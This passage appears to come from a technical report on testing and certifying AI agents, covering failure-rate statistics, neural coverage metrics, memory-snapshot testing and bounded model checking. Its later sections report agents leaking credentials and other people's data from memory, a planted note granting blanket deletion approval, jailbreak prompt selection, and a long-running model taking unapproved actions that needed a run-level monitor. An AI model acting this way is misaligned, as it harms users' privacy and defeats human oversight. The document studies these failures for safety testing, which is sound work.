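Sifakis (2026) takes the opposite view in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*. He argues that engineers can model a traditional system as a set of states and transitions and prove that it has a property, but they can only test a neural network. Tests can reveal defects but cannot prove that there are none, so an examiner can refute a claim about an AI system but never verify it.

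Sifakis also doubts that the usual statistics mean much. Manufacturers of self-driving cars cite the miles they have driven in simulation without showing how those miles relate to the variety of real roads, traffic and weather. Examiners cannot rely on testing only the hardest cases, since experiments show that a driving system may handle a difficult situation and fail in an easier version of it. With language models, people have to interpret the answers before they can count the failures. Sifakis puts the requirement for safety-critical tasks at about 10^−8 failures an hour. Demonstrating that rate would take 300 million failure-free hours, or more than three years of continuous driving by 10,000 cars.

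Sifakis is right that black-box tests cannot prove that something never happens, and the theorem by Wu and colleagues supports him. Nessler and colleagues do not claim to prove the absence of failures either. But Sifakis's argument does not refute claims about how often failures happen. The 3/m limit requires no knowledge of the system's structure and no list of situations to cover, as long as the samples come from real use.

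The more important disagreement is about whether anyone can obtain such samples, but the two sides are closer on this than they appear. Sifakis wants examiners to select scenarios by statistically analyzing real-world situations, and Wiesbrock's method assigns probabilities to a structured description of such situations.

The usefulness of the result then depends on the failure rate that the application can tolerate. Such tests are practical for an office assistant that can tolerate failure in one history in a thousand, but not for an aircraft's flight controls, which require a far lower rate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its most demanding level, but acknowledges that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is hard. Ashmore (2014),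 in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but probably not practical in every case.

Even for the assistant, random sampling is harder than for a classifier of photographs. An examiner cannot test a new version by replaying 3,000 recorded histories, because what a user writes next depends on how the assistant replied. If the new version asks a question that the old one did not, the recording contains no answer. The examiner needs real or simulated users who respond to what the assistant does, over as many interactions as the certificate covers. If the users are simulated, the limit of 3/m applies only to the failure rate in simulated users' histories, and someone has to show that real users behave the same way.

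## What coverage figures show and what they leave out

A clean test record does not show how much of a system's possible behaviour the tests exercised. Examiners often report that amount as a coverage figure. They list items that a test could exercise, count those the tests did exercise, and divide by the length of the list. A score of 90% means that the tests missed a tenth of the items on the list, but more than a tenth of the system may remain untested.

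### The list behind the percentage

| Items on the list | Example of its length | What a covered item can leave untested |
|---|---|---|
| Branches in the program's code | Two for each yes-or-no decision | Other values that take the same branch |
| Transitions between states | 50 for the small controller | Whether the system reached the correct next state |
| Pairs of input settings | 405 for ten settings with three options each | Combinations of three or more settings |
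| Ranges of each neuron's output | 10,000 for 1,000 neurons with ten ranges each | Combinations of neurons |
| Groups of similar hidden vectors | 595 or 1.4 million for the same speech recogniser | Other vectors in the group |
| Scenarios for an agent | As many as the examiner writes | Other histories that fit the same description |

Code coverage is of little use for a neural network because mostly the same code runs for every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons (units that each compute a single number) whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. A standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. Later criteria count more than one item per neuron. *TensorFuzz* (2018) describes one that divides the range of each neuron's output during training into sections and counts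 how many the tests reach.

A coverage figure can depend more on the threshold than on the tests. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the neuron coverage of ordinary test images on eight networks. Average coverage was 85.6% at the lowest of four thresholds and 1.2% at the highest.

Memory also makes neuron coverage harder to compare between tests. An engineer can "unroll" a recurrent network by treating each step as another set of layers, and then measure coverage as usual. *DeepCruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018) points out that the number of layers then depends on the length of the input sequence. A sequence of 200 inputs has ten times as many neurons to cover as a sequence of 20, so the two coverage scores are fractions of different totals.

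### From hidden vectors to a grid

The same group's next method avoids unrolling by counting regions of the network's memory instead of neurons. Du, Xie and colleagues, in *DeepStellar* (2019), proceed as follows:

1. They run the training data through the network and save the hidden vector after every input.
2. They find the directions in which these vectors vary most, keep the first k and ignore the others.
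3. They divide the range of values along each of the k directions into m equal intervals. This produces a grid of m^k cells, and they treat all vectors in a cell as one abstract state.
4. They record which cells the training data visits, and which cell follows which.
5. They run the tests and count how many of the recorded cells and transitions the tests visit.

The basic score is:

**state coverage = cells visited by both training data and tests / cells visited by training data**

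Transition coverage is the same fraction for moves from one cell to the next, including moves that stay in the same cell. Weighted state coverage counts each cell in proportion to the number of training vectors it contains. A separate score covers cells that contain no training vectors.

One of the networks was a speech recogniser with a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers. Du and colleagues measured the coverage of 100 recordings that it had transcribed correctly, using three grids:

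| Directions and intervals | Cells in the grid | Cells visited in training | State coverage | Weighted state coverage | Transition coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 10 | 1,000 | 595 | 67.9% | 99.7% | 23.5% |
| 6 and 10 | 1 million | 65,550 | 13.7% | 81.1% | 0.8% |
| 6 and 20 | 64 million | 1,373,236 | 1.7% | 22.9% | 0.1% |

The same recordings on the same network give coverage figures from 0.1% to 99.7%, each correct under its own definition of coverage. On finer grids the recordings visit more cells, about 23,000 instead of 400, but state coverage falls because the number of cells visited in training grows faster.

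### A hidden state of two numbers

A smaller example shows why no choice of grid solves the problem. Suppose a network's hidden state consists of two numbers between 0 and 1, so each state is a point in a square. The training data reaches every part of the square, and the tests reach eight states: (0.12, 0.15), (0.33, 0.42), (0.21, 0.83), (0.44, 0.61), (0.62, 0.13), (0.91, 0.34), (0.56, 0.72) and (0.83, 0.94).

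| Grid | Cells | Cells the tests visit | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 8 | 8% |

Suppose the network gives a wrong output whenever the first number is between 0.70 and 0.74 and the second is between 0.51 and 0.55. On the 4 × 4 grid, this region lies in the same cell as the test state (0.56, 0.72). The examiner records the cell as covered, although no test has entered the faulty region, which takes up 2.6% of the cell.

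On the 10 × 10 grid, the faulty region lies in one of the 92 empty cells. A test that reaches (0.78, 0.58) would cover that cell but still miss the fault. Covering a cell would rule out a fault there only if all the states in it behaved alike under every future input, but the grid groups states only by how close they are.

Reducing the number of directions hides other faults completely. If the network had a third number in its hidden state and the method ignored it, a fault that depended on that number could occur in any cell, however fine the grid. The coarsest grid for the speech recogniser keeps 3 of 4,096 directions. The ignored directions vary less in the training data, but a rare condition that matters to safety may vary little in training too.

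### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Coverage could still be useful if test suites with higher scores found more faults. Du and colleagues tested this on networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each method started from the same 100 images and altered them for six hours, looking for images that the network misread but a person would still read correctly. The results for one network, averaged over five runs, were:

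| Method | State coverage | Transition coverage | Misread images found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep images that reach new cells | 97.8% | 53.4% | 87,596 |
| Keep images that make new transitions | 97.8% | 96.4% | 41,614 |
| Random changes | 86.2% | 73.9% | 2,219 |
| Neuron coverage of the unrolled network | 65.4% | 26.2% | 300 |

Guiding the search by cells or transitions clearly helped find misread images, but the final coverage scores were a poor guide to how many each method found. The method with the highest transition coverage found fewer than half as many as the method that looked for new cells. Random changes also achieved higher transition coverage than the search for new cells but found only a fortieth as many misread images. On a second network, random changes found more than a quarter as many, so the advantage of searching for new cells varies between networks.

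Harel-Canada and colleagues studied neuron coverage on a larger scale. They ran two standard attack programs on sets of 100 images. These programs make small changes to an image until a network gives a wrong output. The researchers modified the programs to also activate more neurons, and varied the weight given to this second aim. This produced 2,095 test suites. For each combination of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds, they calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of attacks that succeeded.

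Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. As the weight on coverage rose from zero to its maximum, the attacks' average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. Higher coverage also tended to come with less natural images.

An attack that also has to raise neuron coverage can be expected to do worse at its original aim, so these results count more against maximising coverage than against measuring it afterwards. Harel-Canada and colleagues claim only a lack of correlation and do not call the measure useless. They also cite earlier work that raised the same doubt about code coverage in ordinary programs.

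Other studies reached similar conclusions. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment in which Yan and others retrained networks on tests generated to increase coverage, but the networks did not improve as coverage rose. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for earlier, more favourable results. Its preliminary experiments found images that fool a network throughout the finely divided space, while natural images were sparse. The tests in those earlier studies probably found faults because they searched for misleading images, not because they covered more of the space.

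Measures based on the inputs may do better. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl note in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that measures tied to a network's structure are resource-intensive when developers retrain it often, and recommend combining them with measures that don't depend on it. One such measure, input domain coverage, uses a second network to describe each image by a few features and counts which combinations of features the tests include. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that input domain coverage correlates strongly with fault detection.

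### A score without a maximum

Kim and colleagues mainly study neural coverage (NLC), a 2023 measure that uses no thresholds. It adds up how much the neurons' outputs vary, separately and together, over the whole test suite. This avoids arbitrary cut-offs but also removes the list of items to cover. The score has no maximum, so an examiner cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

The NLC coverage score, which is based on the variance of neuron outputs, can fall when the examiner adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger suite includes both original tests. The NLC paper proposes counting a test only if it raises the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests score 62.5 if the smaller outputs come first and 100 if they come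 last.

In Kim and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, running the same tests in a different order changed the coverage score by up to 10.42%. The last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every case, although the score was meant to describe the whole network.

### Language models

Recent work on language models does not support using neuron coverage to find errors. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) evaluated established and newer coverage criteria on several transformer designs, including BERT, GPT-2, LLaMA and T5. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise. Most of the increase in coverage came from the inputs being new, whether or not they caused errors.

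The criteria were better at measuring variety. In 26 of 33 configurations, coverage reflected how widely the inputs were distributed, and in 30 it reflected how many categories they included. Using neuron coverage to generate tests produced only slightly more inputs that fooled the model. The paper gives the gain as 3.35% in one place and 4.56% in another. The models tested are much older and smaller than those in current assistants. But larger models have more neurons to measure, and Ren and colleagues already question whether the benefit justifies the computation it requires.

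Coverage can be more informative when what it measures relates to the kind of fault the examiner is looking for. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) found that ordinary requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, activate neurons differently. *RACC* (2026) identifies directions in a model's internal numbers that correspond to safety concepts, then measures which of these concepts and combinations of them a set of prompts activates. In the paper's own experiments, this method consistently outperformed neuron-based measures, for example at identifying high-quality jailbreak prompts.

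This makes *RACC* a promising tool for choosing attacks to test. But even a full score would cover only the concepts on its list. The office assistant might delete invoices without asking and activate none of these concepts, because the request is harmless and the failure comes from information that was lost from the notes.

### Agents that extend the list themselves

An examiner can test an agent on every scenario in a list, but the result may mean little, for reasons Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) explain in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. One is that testers can divide or limit the range of possible behaviour well enough for a sample to represent the whole. This does not require them to list every behaviour in advance.

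Agents choose which sources to consult, and they may start using tools or additional agents that were not there at certification. If the office assistant passes all 40 scenarios on a list and later gains access to a calendar, its score is still 100%, even though no scenario involves the calendar.

Richard and colleagues also argue that the unit to test is a trajectory, the whole sequence of an agent's steps, including its use of tools and memory. An agent with ten tools has 100 possible pairs of consecutive tool calls, and a single run of 101 calls can include them all. But it has 10^20 possible sequences of 20 calls, even before counting what the agent writes in each call or what its notes contain. Tests can therefore cover every pair while covering almost none of the trajectories.

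They think testing could still support narrower claims, for instance about a bounded set of missions, if the methods mature. A coverage figure can then refer to those missions, as long as something keeps the agent within them.

### Estimating what the tests have not seen

Ecologists face a similar problem when they do not know how many species live in a forest. Researchers on software testing have borrowed their methods, treating each test as a captured animal and each kind of behaviour as a species. The basic estimate is due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together as codebreakers in the Second World War:

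**chance that the next session shows a new behaviour ≈ behaviours seen exactly once / number of sessions**

Suppose an examiner runs 1,000 independent sessions, classifies one main behaviour in each, and finds 50 behaviours that occurred exactly once. The chance that the next session will show a new behaviour is then about 50 / 1,000, or 5%.

The reason is that 50 of the 1,000 sessions show a behaviour that appears in none of the other 999, so a session picked at random has a 5% chance of showing behaviour not seen in the rest. The next session is drawn in the same way, so it should have about the same chance of showing new behaviour. Sampling error here is a percentage point or two. If the examiner records several behaviours per session, the formula instead estimates the average number of new behaviours in the next session.

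A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the minimum number of unseen behaviours. The examiner squares the number of behaviours seen exactly once and divides by double the number seen exactly twice. If 50 behaviours occurred once and 25 occurred twice, the estimated minimum is 50² / (2 × 25) = 50. An examiner who has seen 400 different behaviours would therefore estimate that the tests have covered at most about 89% of all behaviours. The 400 seen behaviours account for about 95% of sessions, because the unseen ones are rare. Neither figure shows whether the unseen behaviours are dangerous.

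The estimates depend on what the examiner counts as one behaviour, though they do not require a complete list. If every differently worded reply counts as a separate behaviour, almost all 1,000 sessions may be unique, and the estimate approaches 100%. If the examiner records only whether the assistant asked before deleting, both behaviours may occur many times, and the estimate is zero. The examiner can therefore change the result without running another test, as with the size of the grid cells.

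Memory causes a more serious problem, as it does for failure rates. If the assistant keeps its notes between sessions, session 1,001 starts from notes that no earlier session had, so it does not come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. If the assistant summarises its notes for the first time after session 1,200, the 5% estimate does not account for any new behaviour that follows.

The examiner can sometimes detect such a change by looking at when new behaviours appeared. If the distribution is stable, the last 100 of the 1,000 sessions should contain five or six new behaviours. If they contain 20, the distribution is probably changing. But a normal count does not show that the distribution will remain stable. The examiner can instead treat each complete history, starting from a reset, as one sample. This has the same limits as it does for failure rates.

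### What an empty cell is good for

The best argument for coverage is that it identifies the items the tests missed. A covered item may still contain a fault, but if the examiner's records are correct, an uncovered item has certainly not been tested. Kim and colleagues defend measures based on a definite list of items for this reason. Developers can understand the missing items and target them, and adding tests never lowers the score. Kim and colleagues also note that full coverage is impractical even for ordinary software, so developers have to decide which gaps matter. Wiesbrock accepts that checks of a network's structure can point to systematic errors, although they do not show how well the system will perform in use.

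For the office assistant, an examiner might list 12 kinds of request and four possible states of the notes: the rule about deletions is new, the rule is several weeks old, a summary has dropped it, or a later note contradicts it. This gives 48 combinations. If the examiner tests each kind of request three times, always while the rule is new, the 36 tests cover 100% of the kinds of request but only 25% of the combinations. The untested combinations include a deletion request after a summary has dropped the rule, as in the invoice case.

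The examiner would learn more from a single test in that cell than from another hundred with a new rule. Filling all 48 cells would still show only that the assistant behaved correctly in the histories the examiner chose for each cell. A certificate that reports coverage should therefore include the list and its empty cells, so that a reader can see which conditions the examiner did not test and which are missing from the list.

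## Testing agents as their memory accumulates

To test the office assistant with a deletion rule that is several weeks old, an examiner needs notes that contain several weeks of work. It is better to let the assistant build up these notes itself than to write them by hand, because the assistant might have recorded the same events differently. The examiner can save copies of the notes along the way, called memory snapshots, and run the same tests on each one. *Remembering More, Risking More* describes such a procedure and applies it to agents with eight memory designs.

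The paper looks for failures that can occur without an attacker. In one example, an assistant at a medical practice has kept notes for months on a patient with diabetes. A second diabetic patient asks about medication. The memory works as its designers intended and retrieves the first patient's notes because they resemble the question. The assistant then copies details from those notes into its reply.

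### Why a rising count misleads

The obvious experiment is to run an agent on a long stream of work and plot its safety violations over time. The researchers did this with the mailbox of one employee of Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. The mailbox held 1,867 emails from January 2000 to August 2001. Over those months, violations accumulated both for the agent with memory and for an agent without any.

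As Enron approached collapse, email volume surged and the topics became more sensitive, so both agents had more and more chances to reveal something they shouldn't. The agent with memory committed more violations than the other, but even the gap between the two curves is hard to interpret. It could widen because the agent had stored more, or because later emails gave it more occasions to misuse what it had stored.

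### The snapshot procedure

To separate these causes, the procedure keeps the test emails the same and changes only the memory:

1. The examiner chooses a fixed set of test inputs, called probes.
2. The examiner resets the agent and replays the first ℓ interactions of a stream, while the agent writes to its memory as usual.
3. The examiner freezes the memory.
4. The agent answers every probe in read-only mode. It can search the memory, but nothing from the probe enters it, so the last probe meets the same memory as the first.
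5. The same model answers the same probes, with the same settings, without memory.
6. The examiner counts the memory-induced violations and repeats the procedure for a larger ℓ.

A violation counts as memory-induced if the answer with memory is unsafe, the answer without memory is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to something the agent retrieved. The result for each length is:

**q(ℓ) = memory-induced violations after ℓ interactions / number of probes**

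Since the probes never change, a rise in q(ℓ) cannot come from harder emails.

This definition would miss the invoice case. An assistant without memory has never seen the rule about deletions, so it would also delete the invoices without asking, and the procedure excludes cases where both answers are unsafe. To catch a failure caused by lost information, the examiner needs to compare against something else, such as a snapshot from just after the user gave the instruction.

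### Eight memory designs

The researchers used two artificial streams of about 4,000 interactions each, along with Enron mailboxes. One stream depicted a medical practice with 13 overlapping patient stories, and the other depicted a university registrar's office over six semesters. They took a snapshot every 200 interactions and ran 40 probes on each snapshot.

Violation rates usually rose as the memory grew, but the rise depended on the agent's design. Agents that searched their whole history for anything similar to the request reached rates of about 0.3 to 0.5 on the artificial streams. The rate for an agent that could retrieve only its most recent items stayed flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2. On the Enron mailboxes the rates were lower, but the trend and the ranking of the designs were the same.

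Broad search is a plausible cause, because it can bring up an outdated fact or an old note about a different person. The researchers also blame summaries. In one example, an agent had read that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. It summarised this as a range of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff, and then told a third employee to expect £20,000.

The evidence against summaries is weaker than the evidence against broad search. One of the designs with a steep rise never summarises anything. Another is described in the paper as a heavy user of summaries, but the appendix scores it only 0.15 out of 1 for how often it retrieves them. The designs also differ in several ways, so comparing eight of them cannot isolate one cause.

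### Unrelated notes can matter too

A second experiment used OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms on which an agent works inside the user's computer environment and keeps its memory in plain text files. In each of 20 probes, the agent came across a workflow note it had written itself that would expose login credentials if followed. The researchers had planted unique strings as the credentials, so a simple program could detect any exposure in the agent's replies, files or tool calls.

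The researchers kept the unsafe note the same and changed only the amount of harmless, unrelated material around it, using 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens. They tested seven combinations of model and platform, using three Claude models and GPT-5.4. The violation rate rose with the length of the memory in all seven. No agent pointed out that the behaviour was unsafe.

An examiner therefore cannot test only the notes relevant to a request and leave out the rest of the file. The researchers suggest two possible reasons why the extra material matters. Safety instructions may lose influence in a longer memory, and routine talk of configurations and services may make access to credentials look normal. Their filler text was both long and about such topics, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Repeating it with filler of the same length about an unrelated subject, such as cookery,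 might separate them.

With 20 probes, small differences between systems mean little. GPT-5.4 reached a rate of 0.10 on OpenClaw and 0.30 on SecLaw, a difference of four probes, which is weak evidence of a large platform effect.

### Hard probes and a fallible judge

For the main test set, the researchers chose harmless emails on which at least one memory design had failed in a pilot run. The rates of 0.3 to 0.5 therefore do not mean that memory spoils a third to a half of ordinary replies. Randomly chosen emails produced the same upward trend at lower rates. Hard probes are useful for comparing designs, but estimating how often memory spoils replies in practice requires probes that represent actual use.

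Another language model judged whether the office assistants' answers were safe. A human annotator checked 855 pairs of answers, one with memory and one without, and agreed with the judge on whether memory had induced a violation in about 91% of them. This agreement is weak evidence that the judge was accurate, because violations were so rare that a judge that never reported any would have agreed with the human on 774 pairs, one fewer than the real judge. The human confirmed 81 of the 161 memory-induced violations that the judge reported, and fewer than a third of those it reported on the registrar stream. The judge missed none of the violations that the human found, so the published rates are upper limits.

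The researchers argue that the judge's errors raise all the rates equally and so cannot create an upward trend. This is plausible for most of the errors, but their audit breaks them down by dataset and type, not by length of memory. In one type of error, the judge mistakes a user's own stored information for somebody else's, which could happen more often as the agent stores more about each user. Two results that don't rely on the judge also support the effect of memory: the experiment with planted credentials, and the human annotator's finding of 83 unsafe answers among the 855 without memory and 177 among the 855 with it.

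If the office assistant passes all 40 probes on one snapshot, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or about 7.2%. With 20 probes, it is about 14%. These limits apply only to that one memory, and only if the probes are a random sample of real requests. Running the same 40 probes on 20 snapshots of one stream gives 800 results, but they all come from a single history, so they cannot justify the limit of about 3/800 that 800 independent passes would. When some probes fail, the range is also wide, since 16 failures in 40 probes are compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 55%.

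Read-only snapshots miss any harm that starts with what the agent writes during the probe. Suppose an email says that a colleague named Dana has approved all future deletions. The assistant thanks the sender, which is a safe answer, and records the approval in its notes. Read-only mode discards that note, so the test misses the deletion it would have caused a week later. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that risk can build up across interactions without showing in tests of single moments, and they want safety assurance to cover whole sequences of interactions. Their article is a perspective piece without new data, but the Dana example shows how this can happen. To test for such harm, the examiner can let the assistant write to a disposable copy of the snapshot and then run a second probe on that copy.

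### Checking notes before the agent answers

By definition, a memory-induced violation requires the agent to retrieve unsuitable content, so *Remembering More, Risking More* tests a monitor that examines the retrieved notes before the agent writes its answer. The monitor compares the people and details in the request with those in each note. It also uses the age of the notes and how closely they match the request. If it predicts a violation, the system can remove the suspect notes, answer without memory, or send the request for verification.

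On test cases not used in training, the monitor caught 97.0% of violations in the medical stream and 98.4% in the registrar stream. But its F1 scores, which combine the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct, were 0.692 and 0.573. These scores imply that only about 54% and 40% of its alarms were correct, even when every violation the judge reported is counted as real.

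Such a monitor could make an assistant safer, but the experiment measured only how well the monitor predicts violations, not how the agents behaved once it intervened. It missed 2% to 3% of violations, so it could not support a claim that they never happen. It also would not help with the invoices, because the problem there is a missing note, not a fault in a retrieved one.

### The right note and the wrong answer

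An agent can also retrieve everything it needs and still act on an outdated fact. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, first looked for this failure in an existing set of questions about long chats. They put all the necessary chat sessions in the model's prompt, so retrieval could not fail. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered 36 of 306 questions wrongly. Two judge models from different developers agreed that in 16 of those answers it had used a stale or incomplete version of the facts in its prompt. Human annotators who checked a small sample used this label less often, so 16 is probably too high.

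In one of these cases, a user had talked at length about a 20-gallon fish tank, described a 5-gallon tank, and mentioned only once a small tank set up for a friend's child. When the user asked how many tanks there were, including the one for the friend's child, the model answered two instead of three. Letting the model reason at length before answering did not help. It got 38 of 50 questions right with extended reasoning and 42 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

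Fan and colleagues then built their own benchmark, StateMemBench. A small program generates each history as a series of events that set, change or cancel facts, and a language model turns the events into natural conversation. The program can compute both the correct answer and the answer a system would give if it made a particular mistake, such as ignoring an update. The benchmark has 322 questions about conversations of about 165 or 600 turns.

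| System, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Whole conversation in the prompt | 14.9% |
| A-Mem, the best existing memory system tested | 19.9% |
| Retrieval by similarity of meaning | 20.5% |
| StateMem, the researchers' own system | 36.3% |

With the whole conversation in the prompt, the model gave the trap answer 64% of the time. Most of StateMem's gain comes from marking facts that later ones have replaced and prompting the model to work out the current answer instead of quoting an old one. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their system mirrors the traps in their benchmark, so its lead there is probably larger than it would be elsewhere. The traps also make all these scores much lower than they would be on ordinary conversations.

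The experiments show that an examiner cannot certify a memory by checking only that it holds the right text. A user might tell an assistant in March to ask before deleting anything, make an exception for drafts in April, and withdraw the exception in May. The assistant may keep all three notes and still follow the one from April. To test for this, the examiner can use the benchmark's method of generating test histories with a program that records which rule is in force at each moment. Some histories should leave the original rule unchanged, as some in StateMemBench do, because an assistant that drops old rules too readily is also unsafe.

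### Choosing the snapshots

The examiner has to decide which memories to save. For the office assistant, four properties are worth varying:

| Property | Why it matters | Snapshots to include |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Searching and summarising may change as the notes grow | Just before and after the first summary, half full, full |
| Content | Different users leave different notes | Several users, including one whose clients have similar names |
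| Order | A later instruction may replace an earlier one | An exception recorded before the general rule, and after it |
| Age | Notes may lose weight as time passes | The same work spread over a week, and over six months |

Taking snapshots at regular intervals is simple and eventually reveals any lasting change. It can miss a temporary one, such as a contradiction in the notes that lasts for 50 interactions until the next summary removes it. The length of the notes is also an imperfect guide to how much they have changed. Lam and colleagues warn that repeated summarising can gradually distort facts, so two files of the same size may differ in reliability if the assistant has rewritten one ten times and the other once.

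Such a plan is practical to run. Five lengths, four users, two orders and two ages give 80 snapshots. One replay can supply all five lengths, so the examiner needs 16 replays. If each has 4,000 interactions and an interaction takes ten seconds, one copy of the assistant finishes them in about a week. Running 40 probes on every snapshot adds 3,200 answers. The 80 snapshots come from only four users, so passing every test would provide little evidence of how often the assistant fails for users in general.

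### What shuffling the history changes

The paper that describes the snapshot procedure also tests whether the order of interactions matters. The same interactions and probes were used, but the interactions were replayed in a different order, first by shuffling blocks of 50 and then by shuffling every interaction separately. The upward trend largely survived the first change, and several designs remained sensitive to the amount of memory after the second. The paper concludes that the stored content is the main cause and order is secondary. One design, which stores its notes in a tree, had much lower violation rates after the full shuffle.

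If order never mattered at all, the examiner would have far fewer memories to consider. Suppose the assistant has handled 200 requests, each of one of five kinds. There are 5^200 possible sequences, or about 10^140. But if only the number of requests of each kind mattered, there would be about 70 million possibilities:

**(204 × 203 × 202 × 201) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 70 million**

The experiment does not justify this reduction. It compared average violation rates, and two memories can have the same average while failing on different probes. An order effect of five percentage points would change the result on only two of the 40 probes. Order also clearly matters for some instructions. The assistant should behave differently depending on whether permission to delete without asking comes before or after the rule to ask.

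The result still helps an examiner decide what to test. An examiner with time for 20 replays would probably learn more from 20 different users than from 20 shuffles of one user's mail. The examiner can then focus the tests of order on instructions that change or cancel each other. Even if order had no effect, 70 million memories would be far too many to test, and real requests come in many more than five kinds.

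### How long tests last

The longest artificial streams in the snapshot experiments have 4,000 interactions, which an office assistant handling 50 requests a day would reach in 80 working days, or about four months. The other experiments are shorter. The planted-credentials test has 20,000 tokens, which would fill about 8% of a one-megabyte notes file at roughly four characters per token. The longest conversations in StateMemBench have about 15,000 tokens.

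The best-known measurements of long tasks provide limited evidence about how agents perform as their memory accumulates. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents on long tasks, rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. Of the 228 tasks in its enlarged set, 31 take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks.

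Those hours measure a task's difficulty, not the agent's running time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 16-hour task may take an agent only a few hours. The tasks are also self-contained, and METR runs each one six times independently. It counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This makes sense for measuring difficulty, but an assistant that keeps notes starts its thousandth task with a memory shaped by the previous 999. An examiner who wants to know how the assistant behaves with last month's notes has to test that separately.

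OpenAI confirms in its July 2026 post on long-horizon models that shorter evaluations can miss serious problems. During limited, monitored internal use, a model built to work for long periods took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. Some sequences of actions led to an outcome that nobody would have approved, although each step looked acceptable on its own. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, added a monitor that follows the whole run, and then restored limited access.

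These failures came mainly from the model's persistence within a run, so they are better evidence of the need for longer tests than of how months of accumulated notes affect a model. OpenAI's finding about memory was that the model stayed aligned for longer after it was trained to remember instructions better on long runs.

OpenAI also replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. But the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour, partly because of randomness and partly because OpenAI could not reconstruct the original environments perfectly. The operator of an office assistant can avoid some of this difficulty by automatically saving the assistant's notes whenever a user reports a failure. The examiner can then add that exact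 memory to the snapshots for the next round of tests.

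## Proving safety for a fixed number of steps

A test on a memory snapshot shows what the office assistant does from one memory with one input. An examiner who has the code or the network's weights can calculate what a system does from a whole set of memories. Suppose a system stores a single number, and at each step it halves that number and adds the input. If the number and the input both lie between 0 and 1, the next number lies between 0 and 1.5. This calculation covers infinitely many combinations of number and input, which a finite number of tests cannot do.

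Such calculations can prove a bounded claim over more steps than exhaustive testing can handle, because a proof does not have to check each sequence individually. The number of steps a proof covers, T, is called its horizon.

### Asking a solver for a violation

For digital circuits and ordinary programs, a standard method is bounded model checking. The examiner writes a single logical formula with separate variables for the state and the input at every step:

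**starting state AND rule for step 1 AND … AND rule for step T AND (violation at step 1 OR … OR violation at step T)**

A program called a SAT solver then looks for values that make the formula true. If it finds some, they describe a history that ends in a violation, and the examiner can replay that history on the real system. If the solver proves that no such values exist, no history of up to T inputs can cause a violation.

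The faulty turnstile that stores a second coin is a small example. The claim is that the bar never turns freely unless someone has put in a coin since the last person passed. The turnstile needs two bits, and the examiner adds a third to track the claim. All three bits start as false.

| Bit | When it is true after a step |
|---|---|
| Unlocked | The input was a coin, or a second coin was stored |
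| Second coin stored | The input was a coin and the turnstile was already unlocked |
| Coin since last passage | The input was a coin, or the bit was already true and nobody passed |

A violation is a push when the first bit is true and the third is false. With T = 3, the solver has three places to look:

- At step 1 the turnstile is still locked, so a push does nothing.
- At step 2 it is unlocked only if the first input was a coin, and then the third bit is true as well.
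- At step 3 it is unlocked only if the second input was a coin, because it cannot have stored a second coin before then. The third bit is again true.

Each case ends in a contradiction, so the formula has no solution. This short argument covers all eight sequences of three inputs.

With T = 4, the solver finds one solution: coin, coin, push, push. The first push lets someone through, the stored coin keeps the turnstile unlocked, and the second push lets another person through with no new coin. Both people have paid, but the claim as written requires a coin between the two pushes.

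The proof for three steps was correct even though the turnstile violates the claim at the fourth. If the solver finds no violation, that proves safety only up to step T. Finding a fault that depends on a slow counter may require a very large T. If the counter in the Boeing 787's generator units worked as its 248-day limit suggests, the formula would need about two billion copies of the one-step rule to reach the overflow.

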